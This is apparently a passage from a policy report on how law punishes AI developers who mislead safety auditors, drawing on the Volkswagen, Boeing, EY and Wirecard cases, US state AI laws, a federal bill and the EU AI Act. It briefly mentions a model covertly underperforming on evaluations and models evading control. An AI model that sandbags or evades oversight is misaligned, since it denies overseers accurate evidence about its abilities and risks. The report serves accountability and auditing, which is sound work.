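The total is $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each car. The two 2016 settlements covered the cars already on the road, partly by buying them back, and the damage to the environment. They included nearly $3 billion for projects to reduce pollution. Africanews' *Volkswagen pleads guilty to US charges over emissions cheating* (2017) reports that the later fines would have been larger if the company had not already spent $11 billion on customers' cars.

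The expected deaths seem to have had little effect on how much Volkswagen paid in the US. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution from the American cars up to that point would cause about 59 early deaths, with a plausible range of 10 to 150. They put the social cost at around $450 million, so Volkswagen's US payments were more than forty times the estimated damage to health. In 2017, Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated that excess pollution from the Volkswagen cars sold in Germany, which the US settlements did not cover, would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe.

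These estimates come from models of how pollution spreads and affects a whole population, so nobody can say which 59 people died because of Volkswagen. A family that lost someone to lung disease could not show that the company's cars were responsible. Although the deaths were the worse harm, car owners received most of the compensation because they could more easily prove their loss, by showing what they had bought and what Volkswagen had told them about it. Similarly, if a deceptive AI developer's model slightly raised the risk of injury for millions of people, its customers would probably be compensated before the people who were injured.

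### Boeing

Unlike Volkswagen's victims, whose number could only be estimated statistically, the people who died in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are known individually. *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2022), an order by Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in northern Texas, explains how a lie about pilot training was connected to their deaths.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a group that decides how much extra training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft. Boeing wanted this group to require no more than Level B training, which pilots can complete on a tablet in a few hours. A higher level could require sessions in a flight simulator, and one of Boeing's chief technical pilots thought it could cost Boeing and its customers tens of millions of dollars.

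The 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. In the original design, MCAS operated only during a sharp high-speed turn that passengers would never experience. Boeing later expanded it to work at much lower speeds, including during take-off and landing. According to the government, two chief technical pilots hid this change from the FAA group. The group approved Level B training in July 2017, and its report did not mention MCAS.

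A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. MCAS had activated on both flights.

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States. The offence was deceiving an FAA group, so prosecutors did not need to prove that the deception caused the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing admitted the facts under a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government would drop the charge if the company complied for three years. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to its airline customers and $500 million to a fund for the families of the dead.

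The Justice Department had not consulted the families. It believed that the crime was against the FAA and that the families were therefore not "crime victims" under a federal law that gives victims the right to be informed and heard. The families challenged this, so the court had to decide whether the deception had caused the deaths.

O'Connor asked whether the passengers would have died without the fraud, and whether deaths of this general kind were a foreseeable result of it. He found that if the FAA group had known about the change to MCAS, it would have required the much more demanding Level D training. Aviation authorities abroad routinely followed the group's decisions, so better training would have reached foreign pilots too. He concluded that the crashes would not have happened without Boeing's fraud. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Paul Cassell on Boeing Jeffrey Epstein and Remedies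 for Not Conferring* quotes his finding that the loss of life was "a reasonably foreseeable consequence" of the conspiracy.

The ruling is the best precedent for linking a lie told to an evaluator with later deaths, but it depended on unusually good evidence. Boeing had admitted what it hid, the FAA group's likely decision was known, and neither Boeing nor the government contradicted the factual evidence from the families' experts. The families also had to prove causation only on the balance of probabilities, because they were seeking victims' rights, not a conviction for the deaths. AI auditors have no set outcomes like Level B and Level D to choose between, so unless the audit contract specifies what happens to a model that fails, a court would have to guess what the auditor and the developer would have done if the auditor had been told the truth.

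Being recognised as victims gave the families less power than they had hoped. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts the later history of the case. In February 2023, O'Connor held that the department had violated the families' rights, but that he had no authority to change the agreement. In May 2024, the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the court rejected the plea deal in December 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

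In May 2025, the department agreed not to prosecute. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the deal required another $243.6 million fine, another $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he thought he had no authority to refuse, but he said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court declined to rehear the case in May. Boeing therefore has no conviction for a fraud that it admitted and that a court found had led to 346 deaths.

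The U.S. Department of Justice based Boeing's maximum fine on the company's gain from the offence, so the deaths in the crashes did not affect it. In its 2024 plea filing, the department calculated that gain as $243.6 million. Federal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain, which made the maximum $487.2 million. Boeing reported the same total to investors under the 2025 agreement and had paid half of it in 2021.

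The law also allows a fine of up to twice the financial loss the crime caused, unless working out the loss would complicate or prolong the sentencing too much. If a court had treated the $1.77 billion that Boeing owed its airline customers as their loss, the maximum would have been $3.54 billion, about seven times the maximum based on Boeing's gain. Using the gain was simpler, but the fine then reflected only what Boeing saved by lying and left out the harm to others.

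Civil courts measure the loss to each family. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) reports that a Chicago jury awarded $29 million in August to the family of a United Nations employee killed in the Ethiopian crash. The two funds in the criminal case come to about $2.7 million per person killed. Boeing's entire criminal fine is about 17 times the jury's award.

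### Ernst & Young

The EY case is a purer example of process harm, because the US government imposed a $100 million penalty without proving that any investor had lost money. The SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) describes two kinds of misconduct. Over several years, a significant number of the firm's auditors cheated on the ethics part of the exams for an accounting licence, and on courses they had to take to keep their licences. When the SEC investigated, EY made a submission implying that it had no current problem with cheating.

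EY had in fact received a report of possible cheating on an ethics exam. Its own investigation confirmed that staff had cheated, and its senior lawyers discussed the matter with senior managers, but the firm still did not correct what it had told the SEC. This is an example of the failure to correct described earlier, and it shows that a regulator can punish a firm for staying silent after an earlier answer has misled the regulator.

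EY admitted the facts and agreed to pay $100 million, the largest penalty the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm. It also had to hire two outside consultants, one to review its ethics policies and the other to examine why it had left the misleading submission uncorrected. The SEC found that the firm had broken a professional rule on integrity, committed acts discreditable to the profession and failed to maintain an adequate system of quality control. In its announcement, the SEC did not identify any faulty audits or any investors who lost money.

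The downstream view explains the penalty for cheating better than the penalty for the submission. Cheating makes bad audits more likely, so the SEC could have been punishing a risk to investors. Misleading the SEC did not make EY's auditors any less competent, but it made it harder for the SEC to learn how many of them had cheated. The SEC presented both the cheating and the submission as failures of integrity by a firm that other people rely on to catch dishonesty.

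The case is less helpful on how large such a penalty should be. The SEC's announcement gives no formula for the $100 million. Bramwell (2022), in *EY Nailed With Record $100 Million Fine From the SEC*, compares it with the $50 million that KPMG, another large accounting firm, paid in 2019 after its staff cheated on training exams. The $50 million difference is not a reliable measure of the penalty for misleading the SEC, because the cases differed in other ways. For example, KPMG's penalty also covered its use of confidential information about which of its audits a regulator planned to inspect.

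### Wirecard

Wirecard is the closest of the four cases to a developer deceiving a private auditor. Its accounts showed large sums that trustees supposedly held in Asian banks, and its auditor, EY's German firm, received documents confirming the balances. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines said that such documents were false. Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

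German commercial law makes it a crime for a company's managers to give its auditor false information, even if no loss is proved. In March 2022, Munich prosecutors brought a much broader case against Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other former managers. The charges included false accounting, market manipulation, breach of trust and fraud. The fraud charges concerned about €3.1 billion that banks and other investors had provided to the company. The trial opened in December 2022, and Braun denied the charges.

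Wirecard's lenders could point to the money they had lent, but its shareholders found it harder to say how much the false confirmations had cost them. The company was worth more than €20 billion at its peak, but much of that value existed only because investors believed the false accounts. Someone who bought shares before the fraud began and never sold may have lost little beyond the gains the fraud had created, while someone who bought at the peak lost nearly everything they paid. AI investors could face the same difficulty if a false safety audit had raised a developer's share price.

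Regulators may also penalize a deceived auditor for what it failed to check. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its Wirecard audits and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years. A year earlier, EY's American firm had paid the SEC $100 million over exam cheating. The amount of harm does not explain the difference between the fines, since investors lost billions at Wirecard and the SEC had not shown that the cheating cost them anything. The comparison is imperfect, because the regulators worked under different laws, EY was itself deceived at Wirecard, and the ban could cost it far more than the fine.

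### Guilt, penalties and compensation

| Case | Who was deceived | Basis of guilt or charges | What the money reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Regulators and customers | Deception, obstruction and false import statements | Mostly the cars and the environmental damage, plus penalties |
| Boeing | FAA evaluators | Conspiracy to obstruct their work by deceit | Boeing's gain for the fine, with separate payments to airlines and families |
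| EY | The SEC | Breach of professional integrity | No stated loss or gain |
| Wirecard | Auditors, lenders and investors | False accounting, fraud and other charges | About €3.1 billion from lenders and investors in the fraud charges |

The cases mostly support the rule that guilt depends on the deception, while compensation requires a provable loss. The rule is weaker for fines, which do not generally depend on the harm.

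It is also hard to know how far the amounts follow a legal principle. Volkswagen, Boeing and EY all reached agreements with the government, so the amounts partly depended on what each side would accept. A company may pay more to avoid a trial, and prosecutors may accept less because they could lose at trial.

The danger a lie creates has little effect on the punishment. The federal sentencing guidelines have long added two offense levels when a fraudster knowingly or recklessly risks death or serious injury. Kousisis received 20 levels for a disputed financial loss on work that satisfied the customer. Under rules like these, a developer that lied about a biological weapons filter could receive a lighter sentence than one that overcharged a customer, if nobody had yet exploited the filter. The financial and industrial cases offer little precedent for grading such lies by their danger, so the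 strongest case for doing so has to come from the arguments about risk.

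## Which laws punish misleading an AI safety auditor?

None of the main US laws on advanced AI expressly forbids a developer from misleading its safety auditor. Laws in California, New York and Illinois come closest by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk. The bans don't specify an audience, so they appear to cover what a developer tells an auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationwide but has a narrower ban on lying. The European Union's AI Act punishes giving misleading information to officials and certain designated assessors, but not to most of the evaluators that AI developers now hire.

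| Law | Whose statements | Made to whom | State of mind | Must harm follow? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (only large ones pay penalties) | Anyone | Good-faith, reasonable statements exempt | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Anyone | As in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Anyone | As in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
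| FRONTIER bill, deployment reports | Frontier developers | The public | Knowing | No | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER bill, follow-up reports | Very large frontier developers | The Commerce Department | Not stated | No | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Companies the Act covers | Notified bodies and national authorities | Not stated, but affects the fine | No | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
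| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission | Intentional or negligent | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day. The auditors that six companies must hire under the White House Accord will start work at about the time two of the three state bans take effect.

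### The state bans

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes it as modelled on the laws in California and New York. The Act bars "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

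California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Public.Law reproduces the ban in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York's RAISE Act contains the same ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A false answer to an auditor's question probably violates these bans even if nobody else hears it, but no court has interpreted them. A developer could argue that legislators had only public statements in mind. The Illinois ban is in a section mostly about documents that developers must publish, and courts are often reluctant to stretch a penalty beyond its clear meaning. But the broader reading is more natural, because the same section creates the compulsory audit and uses the word "publish" where publication is meant. The federal bill also limits its ban to particular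 reports, and the state legislators could have done the same.

The bans cover a much narrower range of subjects. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. This clearly covers a lie about a biological weapons filter, but almost certainly not one about how often a chatbot encourages suicidal users, because those deaths would not come from a single incident of a listed kind. The definition also depends on computing power, so these laws would not punish a developer for lying about a dangerous model that it had trained with fewer than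 10^26 operations.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the Illinois penalty clause applies only to large ones. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), has the same limit. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue would therefore break the law by lying to its auditor about catastrophic risk, but would not face the law's penalty.

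The penalties in the state AI laws also apply to the company, so a manager who signs a false written representation does not personally face a fine or prison under them. In Britain, a manager who misled a financial auditor could.

### Good faith

In Illinois, the ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement can still break the law. This is close to the negligence standard that the SEC uses for financial audits.

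A developer in Anthropic's position, unaware that its biological weapons filter was off on its contractors' platforms, could sincerely tell its auditor that the filter ran on every platform. But if nobody had looked at the contractor platforms for months, a court could find that the developer had no reasonable basis for saying "every".

The same test applies when the developer's model has distorted the evidence. A developer that didn't check whether its model was covertly underperforming would have a weaker defence now that OpenAI has published its findings on GPT-6 Astra.

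A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the exception among changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A good argument for the exception is that developers would say less to auditors if every mistake could bring a fine. But without agreed testing standards, courts will find it hard to decide what was reasonable.

### Severity without a definition

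A developer can break the state bans without injuring anyone or causing financial loss. Harm could still affect the penalty, which in California and Illinois depends on the "severity of the violation". The Illinois General Assembly did not define severity. An attorney general could measure it by the damage to the audit, the danger the lie concealed, or any injury that followed. These measures could lead to very different results for a developer that hid a failed filter test and was caught before release.

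The legislative findings in New York's amended law support grading penalties by danger. According to the New York State Senate text, safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A court could reasonably apply the same idea to penalties and treat a lie about a weapons safeguard as severe before anyone exploits the weakness. Illinois's Act has no such statement, but its definition of catastrophic risk suggests the same approach because it covers harm that could happen.

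The maximum also depends on how a court counts violations. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office gave the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois uses the same figures. If a developer repeats one false claim in five separate answers to its auditor, a court could count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or five, with a maximum of $13 million. The Illinois Act does not settle which count applies.

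Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty in Illinois. Injured users and deceived auditors have no right to sue under the Act. It leaves other laws in place, so a victim could still sue for deceit or negligence, but causation would be hard to prove.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models and must report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and audits.

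That section also bans false statements, so an auditor who discovers that the developer has lied to it has found a possible breach of one of the rules it was hired to check. The auditor should describe the breach in its report if it is material. This is useful because auditors might otherwise treat a false answer as a problem with the evidence and not report it.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits may be sensible for a document describing a weapons filter's weaknesses, but they make it harder for an auditor to notice that a record has changed since the last visit.

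The right of access can be hard to enforce, because the penalty clause covers a developer that fails to have an audit performed but doesn't mention one that has an audit performed and withholds documents. The attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the required access was not the audit the Act requires. That argument is sound if the auditor saw almost nothing, but doubtful if the developer withheld a single important file. If the developer also said that no such file existed, the false statement would be easier to penalise than the withholding.

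The six kinds of misleading conduct described earlier would fare differently under the Illinois ban.

| Conduct | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Invented or altered records | Yes, even if the conclusion they support is true |
| Selective disclosure | Yes, if what the developer hands over is misleading without the rest |
| Unrepresentative test subject | Yes, if the developer describes it as the model or setting that users get |
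| Preparation aimed at the auditor's tests | Doubtful, unless the developer makes a false statement about it |
| Obstruction of access | Not by itself |
| Failure to correct | Doubtful, until the developer repeats the claim |

The invented log is an easier case here than under the SEC's rule on manipulation. A developer that hands over a log of a test nobody ran has made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. It doesn't matter that the filter works if the false log was material to the auditor.

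The ban is weakest when a developer changes the evidence without making a false statement. If engineers tighten a filter for the week of the audit and don't tell the auditor, the attorney general would have to argue that offering a system for testing implies that it is the one normally in use. A court might well agree, but a clause against manipulating an audit would remove the doubt.

The Act also does not clearly require a developer to correct an answer that it later finds was false. Each large developer must file a statement with the state emergency management agency giving its addresses, major owners and contacts, and the agency can charge $1,000 for each day that false information in the statement goes uncorrected. No equivalent penalty applies to a false statement to an auditor about a weapons filter.

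An auditor who uncovers a lie may have trouble telling the attorney general. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain why. The Act allows the developer to keep those redactions even if the attorney general asks to see the report.

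A developer couldn't lawfully redact a finding just because it is embarrassing, since that doesn't make it a trade secret. But the passage that explains a lie to the auditor might also describe a vulnerability, which would give the developer a legitimate reason to redact much of it. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. It doesn't require the auditor to tell anyone in government about a suspected lie.

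SB 813 and AB 1405, which California passed in September 2026, regulate auditors, so SB 53 remains the state's AI law on what developers may say.

### The federal bill

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), co-written by Representative Lori Trahan, in the U.S. House in July. It would require large frontier developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which is harder than checking compliance, and would report at least every six months.

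Auditors and verifiers would both have better access than in Illinois, including to staff and systems as well as documents. A developer that refused access could pay up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first.

The bill does much less about lying. Its general ban covers only the report that a developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified model. In that report, a developer must not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression". The second phrase describes a half-truth well, but the ban would not cover a developer that was merely reckless. The bill also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this hardly matters because the ban already requires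 a knowing falsehood.

No clause in the bill expressly punishes a developer for lying to the auditor or the verifier. The closest one sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in the developer's later report to the Commerce Department. After the verifier reports, the developer has 14 days to tell it in writing how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. The developer must include that opinion in its report to the department, which is due within 30 days of receiving the verifier's original report.

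Suppose a developer tells its verifier that it has repaired a faulty monitoring system when it hasn't, and the verifier approves the repair. The developer would be making a material omission if it then sent the approval to the Commerce Department without mentioning that the repair never happened. The same reasoning might cover a falsified test result from the original assessment, because the developer would be passing on a favourable finding that it knew had no basis. But the penalty would then depend on what the developer wrote afterwards, so a developer that confessed before filing the report might not be penalised for the original lie.

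The government could also treat a falsified record as a denial of access, since a developer that supplies an altered log has withheld the real one. A court might accept this argument, especially if the verifier had asked for the original. The developer would reply that the bill covers misrepresentation separately and that Congress chose to punish it only when it appears in certain documents.

Section 1001, the federal false-statement law, could fill part of the gap. Prosecutors could use it more easily against lies told to a licensed verifier than against lies told to an ordinary private evaluator, because the verifier would report directly to a federal department.

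The bill is harsher on the verifier than on the developer. A verifier must not knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in its reports, and it can lose its licence for several reasons, including if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate precautions. It can keep the licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier that the developer had deceived couldn't show this, because it wouldn't have known about the problem. Under the bill as introduced, an honest verifier could therefore lose its licence over a lie for which no clause expressly penalises the developer. The rule encourages verifiers to be suspicious, but it needs an exception for one that did competent work and was deceived.

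The bill would also override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning safety disclosures, outside auditing or incident reports. These disclosures include information a developer gives to "any State, member of the public, or other person", which is broad enough to include an auditor. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

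The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) justifies this on the ground that the bill overrides state law only where it sets its own rules. That is true of auditing in general, but the bill contains no replacement for a state ban that covers lies to a private auditor. Congress could fix this with one sentence forbidding a developer to mislead an auditor or verifier by statement, omission or manipulation of evidence.

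The bill's future is uncertain. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, with the Science Committee to consider some parts. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI bill in December. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, so a state ban on misleading auditors might survive. The current Congress ends in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

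### The European Union

Article 99(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or a "notified body" in reply to a request. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has designated to check whether certain high-risk products meet the Act's requirements. The article is unusual because it explicitly covers some private assessors. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

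This is the closest existing AI rule to a ban on misleading an auditor. It covers incomplete answers as well as false ones, and a company can break it without causing injury or intending to deceive anyone, though authorities consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently when setting the fine. The rule's weakness is that it only covers replies to requests, so a company may have a defence if it volunteers a misleading document or fails to mention a second system.

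Unlike METR or SecureBio, notified bodies assess particular high-risk systems, such as some used for biometric identification, and don't normally audit the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. A European developer would not violate Article 99(5) by lying to an evaluator it had voluntarily hired to test its model's knowledge of biological weapons.

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models who intentionally or negligently give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuse it access to a model for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined up to €150 million.

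The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a developer that misled them would probably be misleading the Commission. A developer that misled an evaluator it had chosen itself could still face a fine if it sent the resulting report to the Commission as evidence of safety, but the offence would be deceiving the Commission, not the evaluator. As in the federal bill, a private auditor gets most of its protection indirectly, when its conclusions reach a government.

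### Consumer, securities and contract law

If no AI law applies, consumer-protection law may, most clearly when the developer advertises the audit result. A company that tells customers its model passed an independent safety audit, knowing that the auditor saw falsified tests, has misled them about the product. The US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against such deception even if the model has injured no one.

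A lie that a developer tells only to its auditor is harder to punish, as New York law illustrates. The National Law Review reports that the state's FAIR Business Practices Act lets the attorney general act against even a single deceptive practice. An early version of the Act included a statement of purpose that rejected court decisions limiting the attorney general to "consumer-oriented" conduct. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* explains that the state later repealed this statement. The repeal doesn't settle whether the attorney general can act on a private lie to an auditor, but it removes one of the better arguments for that power.

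Securities law protects investors, while state AI laws mostly don't. Illinois's law, for example, doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage when determining whether a risk is catastrophic. Under securities law, a developer that cites an audit it passed by deceit when selling shares may have misled buyers with a half-truth. This could matter soon, since Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would have to show that the audit was important to them, which may be easier if the company's sales depend on its reputation for safety than if it makes most of its money elsewhere.

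Securities law probably would not punish a developer for misleading a safety auditor if the developer never mentioned the audit to investors, because the SEC's rule on misleading auditors covers only financial audits.

**The audit contract** could close many of these gaps without new legislation. The developer can promise that its evidence is accurate and complete, that the tested model is the one it will release, and that it will report any change or error within a fixed number of days. It can also agree to let the auditor publicly withdraw a report if the developer breaks any of these promises. The promises would cover a tightened filter or a late correction more clearly than any of the state bans. They would also apply to subjects other than catastrophic risk, and to small developers not covered by the state penalties.

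Contract terms against misleading an auditor are hard to enforce. An auditor that sues for breach normally recovers its own losses, which may be little more than the cost of repeating the work. Users and competitors usually can't sue under a contract they didn't sign. The auditor may also be reluctant to sue one of its few potential customers. The contract could set a fixed payment for deception in advance, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. In Illinois, a clause that paid the auditor more for finding a lie would also risk breaking the rule that payment must not depend on the audit's results. Giving the auditor a right to publish would be safer, since it costs little to exercise and a developer concerned about its reputation would take it seriously.

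Customers are in a stronger position because they can make an honest audit a condition of the sale. A hospital or government department that buys an AI system on those terms can cancel the contract and recover its money if the developer misled the auditor. Such a condition would also strengthen a wire fraud case.

### Employees who report a lie

Employees are often best placed to know that a log is false, so whistleblower protection affects whether these penalties are ever used. California's *SB 53* forbids frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against certain employees who report dangers or violations. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague who is also covered by the law and has the power to investigate the problem.

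The independent auditor is not on that list, so SB 53 does not clearly protect an engineer at a California developer who tells a visiting auditor that the test results are incomplete. To be clearly protected, the engineer would have to tell the attorney general or a manager instead, which is a much bigger step than answering a question truthfully. Anthropic lets its employees talk to METR, but that permission does not give them a legal right to keep their jobs afterwards.

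SB 53's whistleblower protection also leaves out many of the people who might notice a problem. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but contractors were removed from the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. A contractor who had noticed dangerous answers getting through on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms would not have had this protection for reporting them.

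The Illinois Act has a similar list of protected employees and recipients, but it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses, in good faith, any violation of the AI law. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure and isn't limited to safety staff, so an accountant who told the auditor about a falsified test would appear to be protected. This protection is broader than California's, although "employee" may still exclude many contractors.

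Large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting system and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. Officers and directors see the reports each quarter, except that those accused of wrongdoing don't see the accusations against them. A report could alert the board to a false statement before the auditor finishes its work, and the developer would then find it hard to claim that it still believed the statement.

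The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York depend on the state's general employment law. The FRONTIER bill as introduced has no such section either. It probably wouldn't override state whistleblower protections, because they don't concern disclosures by developers, outside audits or incident reports. But an employee protected for reporting a violation of the Illinois Act would gain much less from that protection if federal law made the Act's ban on false statements unenforceable.

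The EU's general whistleblower rules protect workers beyond employees, including contractors, and cover violations of the AI Act. They mainly protect people who report inside the company or to the authorities. A law intended to expose deception in audits should explicitly protect employees and contractors who report to the auditor, because auditors already interview staff and are likely to ask about the evidence before any regulator does.

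## How large must a sanction be, and who should bear it?

A penalty deters a developer from deceiving its auditor only if the developer expects to lose more by lying than it would gain. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave this idea its standard form. He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in another way. For a company that cares only about its average gain or loss, the condition for deterrence is:

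p × F > G

To deter lying, the penalty F must exceed G/p, where G is the gain from lying and p is the chance that the developer ends up paying the penalty.

Suppose that deceiving an auditor lets a developer release a model earlier and earn $200 million, and that the developer has a 20% chance of paying the penalty. The penalty must then exceed $1 billion. The table shows what a developer would expect to pay under three maximum penalties modelled on the AI laws and the federal bill.

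| Maximum penalty | Total | Expected cost at a 20% chance | Expected cost at a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap (first violation, US states) | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.9 million |
| $1 million a day for 180 days (FRONTIER bill) | $180 million | $36 million | $162 million |
| 3% of a $40 billion turnover (EU) | $1.2 billion | $240 million | $1.08 billion |

At a 20% chance of being penalized, only the European fine would deter this lie, and it would stop working below about 17%. That fine applies to misleading the European Commission, not a private auditor. At a 90% chance, the required penalty falls to about $222 million. A penalty of $1 million a day would reach that amount in 223 days, but would have to run for more than 1,000 days to deter the lie at a 20% chance. The penalty capped at $1 million could never deter the lie by itself, because even a developer certain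 to pay it would keep $199 million.

The penalty in the formula covers everything the developer loses when the lie comes out, including customers who leave and any gain that a regulator takes back. If the developer has to give up the $200 million, the rest of the penalty must exceed $800 million when the chance of detection is 20%, but only about $22 million when it is 90%.

Becker counts only offences that end in a conviction. If somebody exposes 20% of lies but prosecutors can prove only half of those, the chance of conviction is 10% and the penalty must exceed $2 billion. Even 20% may be too high for an AAL-1 audit, which can't detect intentional concealment. Exposure would then depend on employees, leaks and later accidents.

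A government could make up for a low chance of detection with enormous penalties, which would save money on investigators. Becker showed that this is the cheapest policy if offenders care only about the average outcome. But a developer can't pay more than it owns, and Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe. Enormous penalties also frighten honest developers. If an honest developer sees a 1% chance that a regulator will wrongly find that it lied, a $1 billion penalty costs it $10 million on average, at least 16 times the price of an AAL-1 audit. A $222 million penalty costs it about $2.2 million on average.

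Raising the chance of detection, through the audit designs discussed in the next section, is therefore better than raising the penalty further, provided that better detection doesn't produce more false accusations. Becker cites some evidence for this from studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of the punishment did. The crimes included burglary and robbery, so the studies are weak evidence about how companies behave.

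### Sanctions other than fines

A fine moves money from the developer to someone else, so society loses little beyond the cost of collecting it. Becker points out that most other punishments also hurt people other than the offender. In AI those people would mostly be users and customers, so a sanction that hurts them needs to achieve something a fine can't.

The mildest option is for the auditor to withdraw its opinion. This deters a developer that sought the audit to win customers, but has little effect on one whose customers never asked for it. Withdrawal may also hurt customers, such as a hospital that chose the model because of the audit and now has to check or replace it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors flag or downgrade a certificate while they review a material change. An auditor that suspected a lie could do the same to warn customers before it finished investigating.

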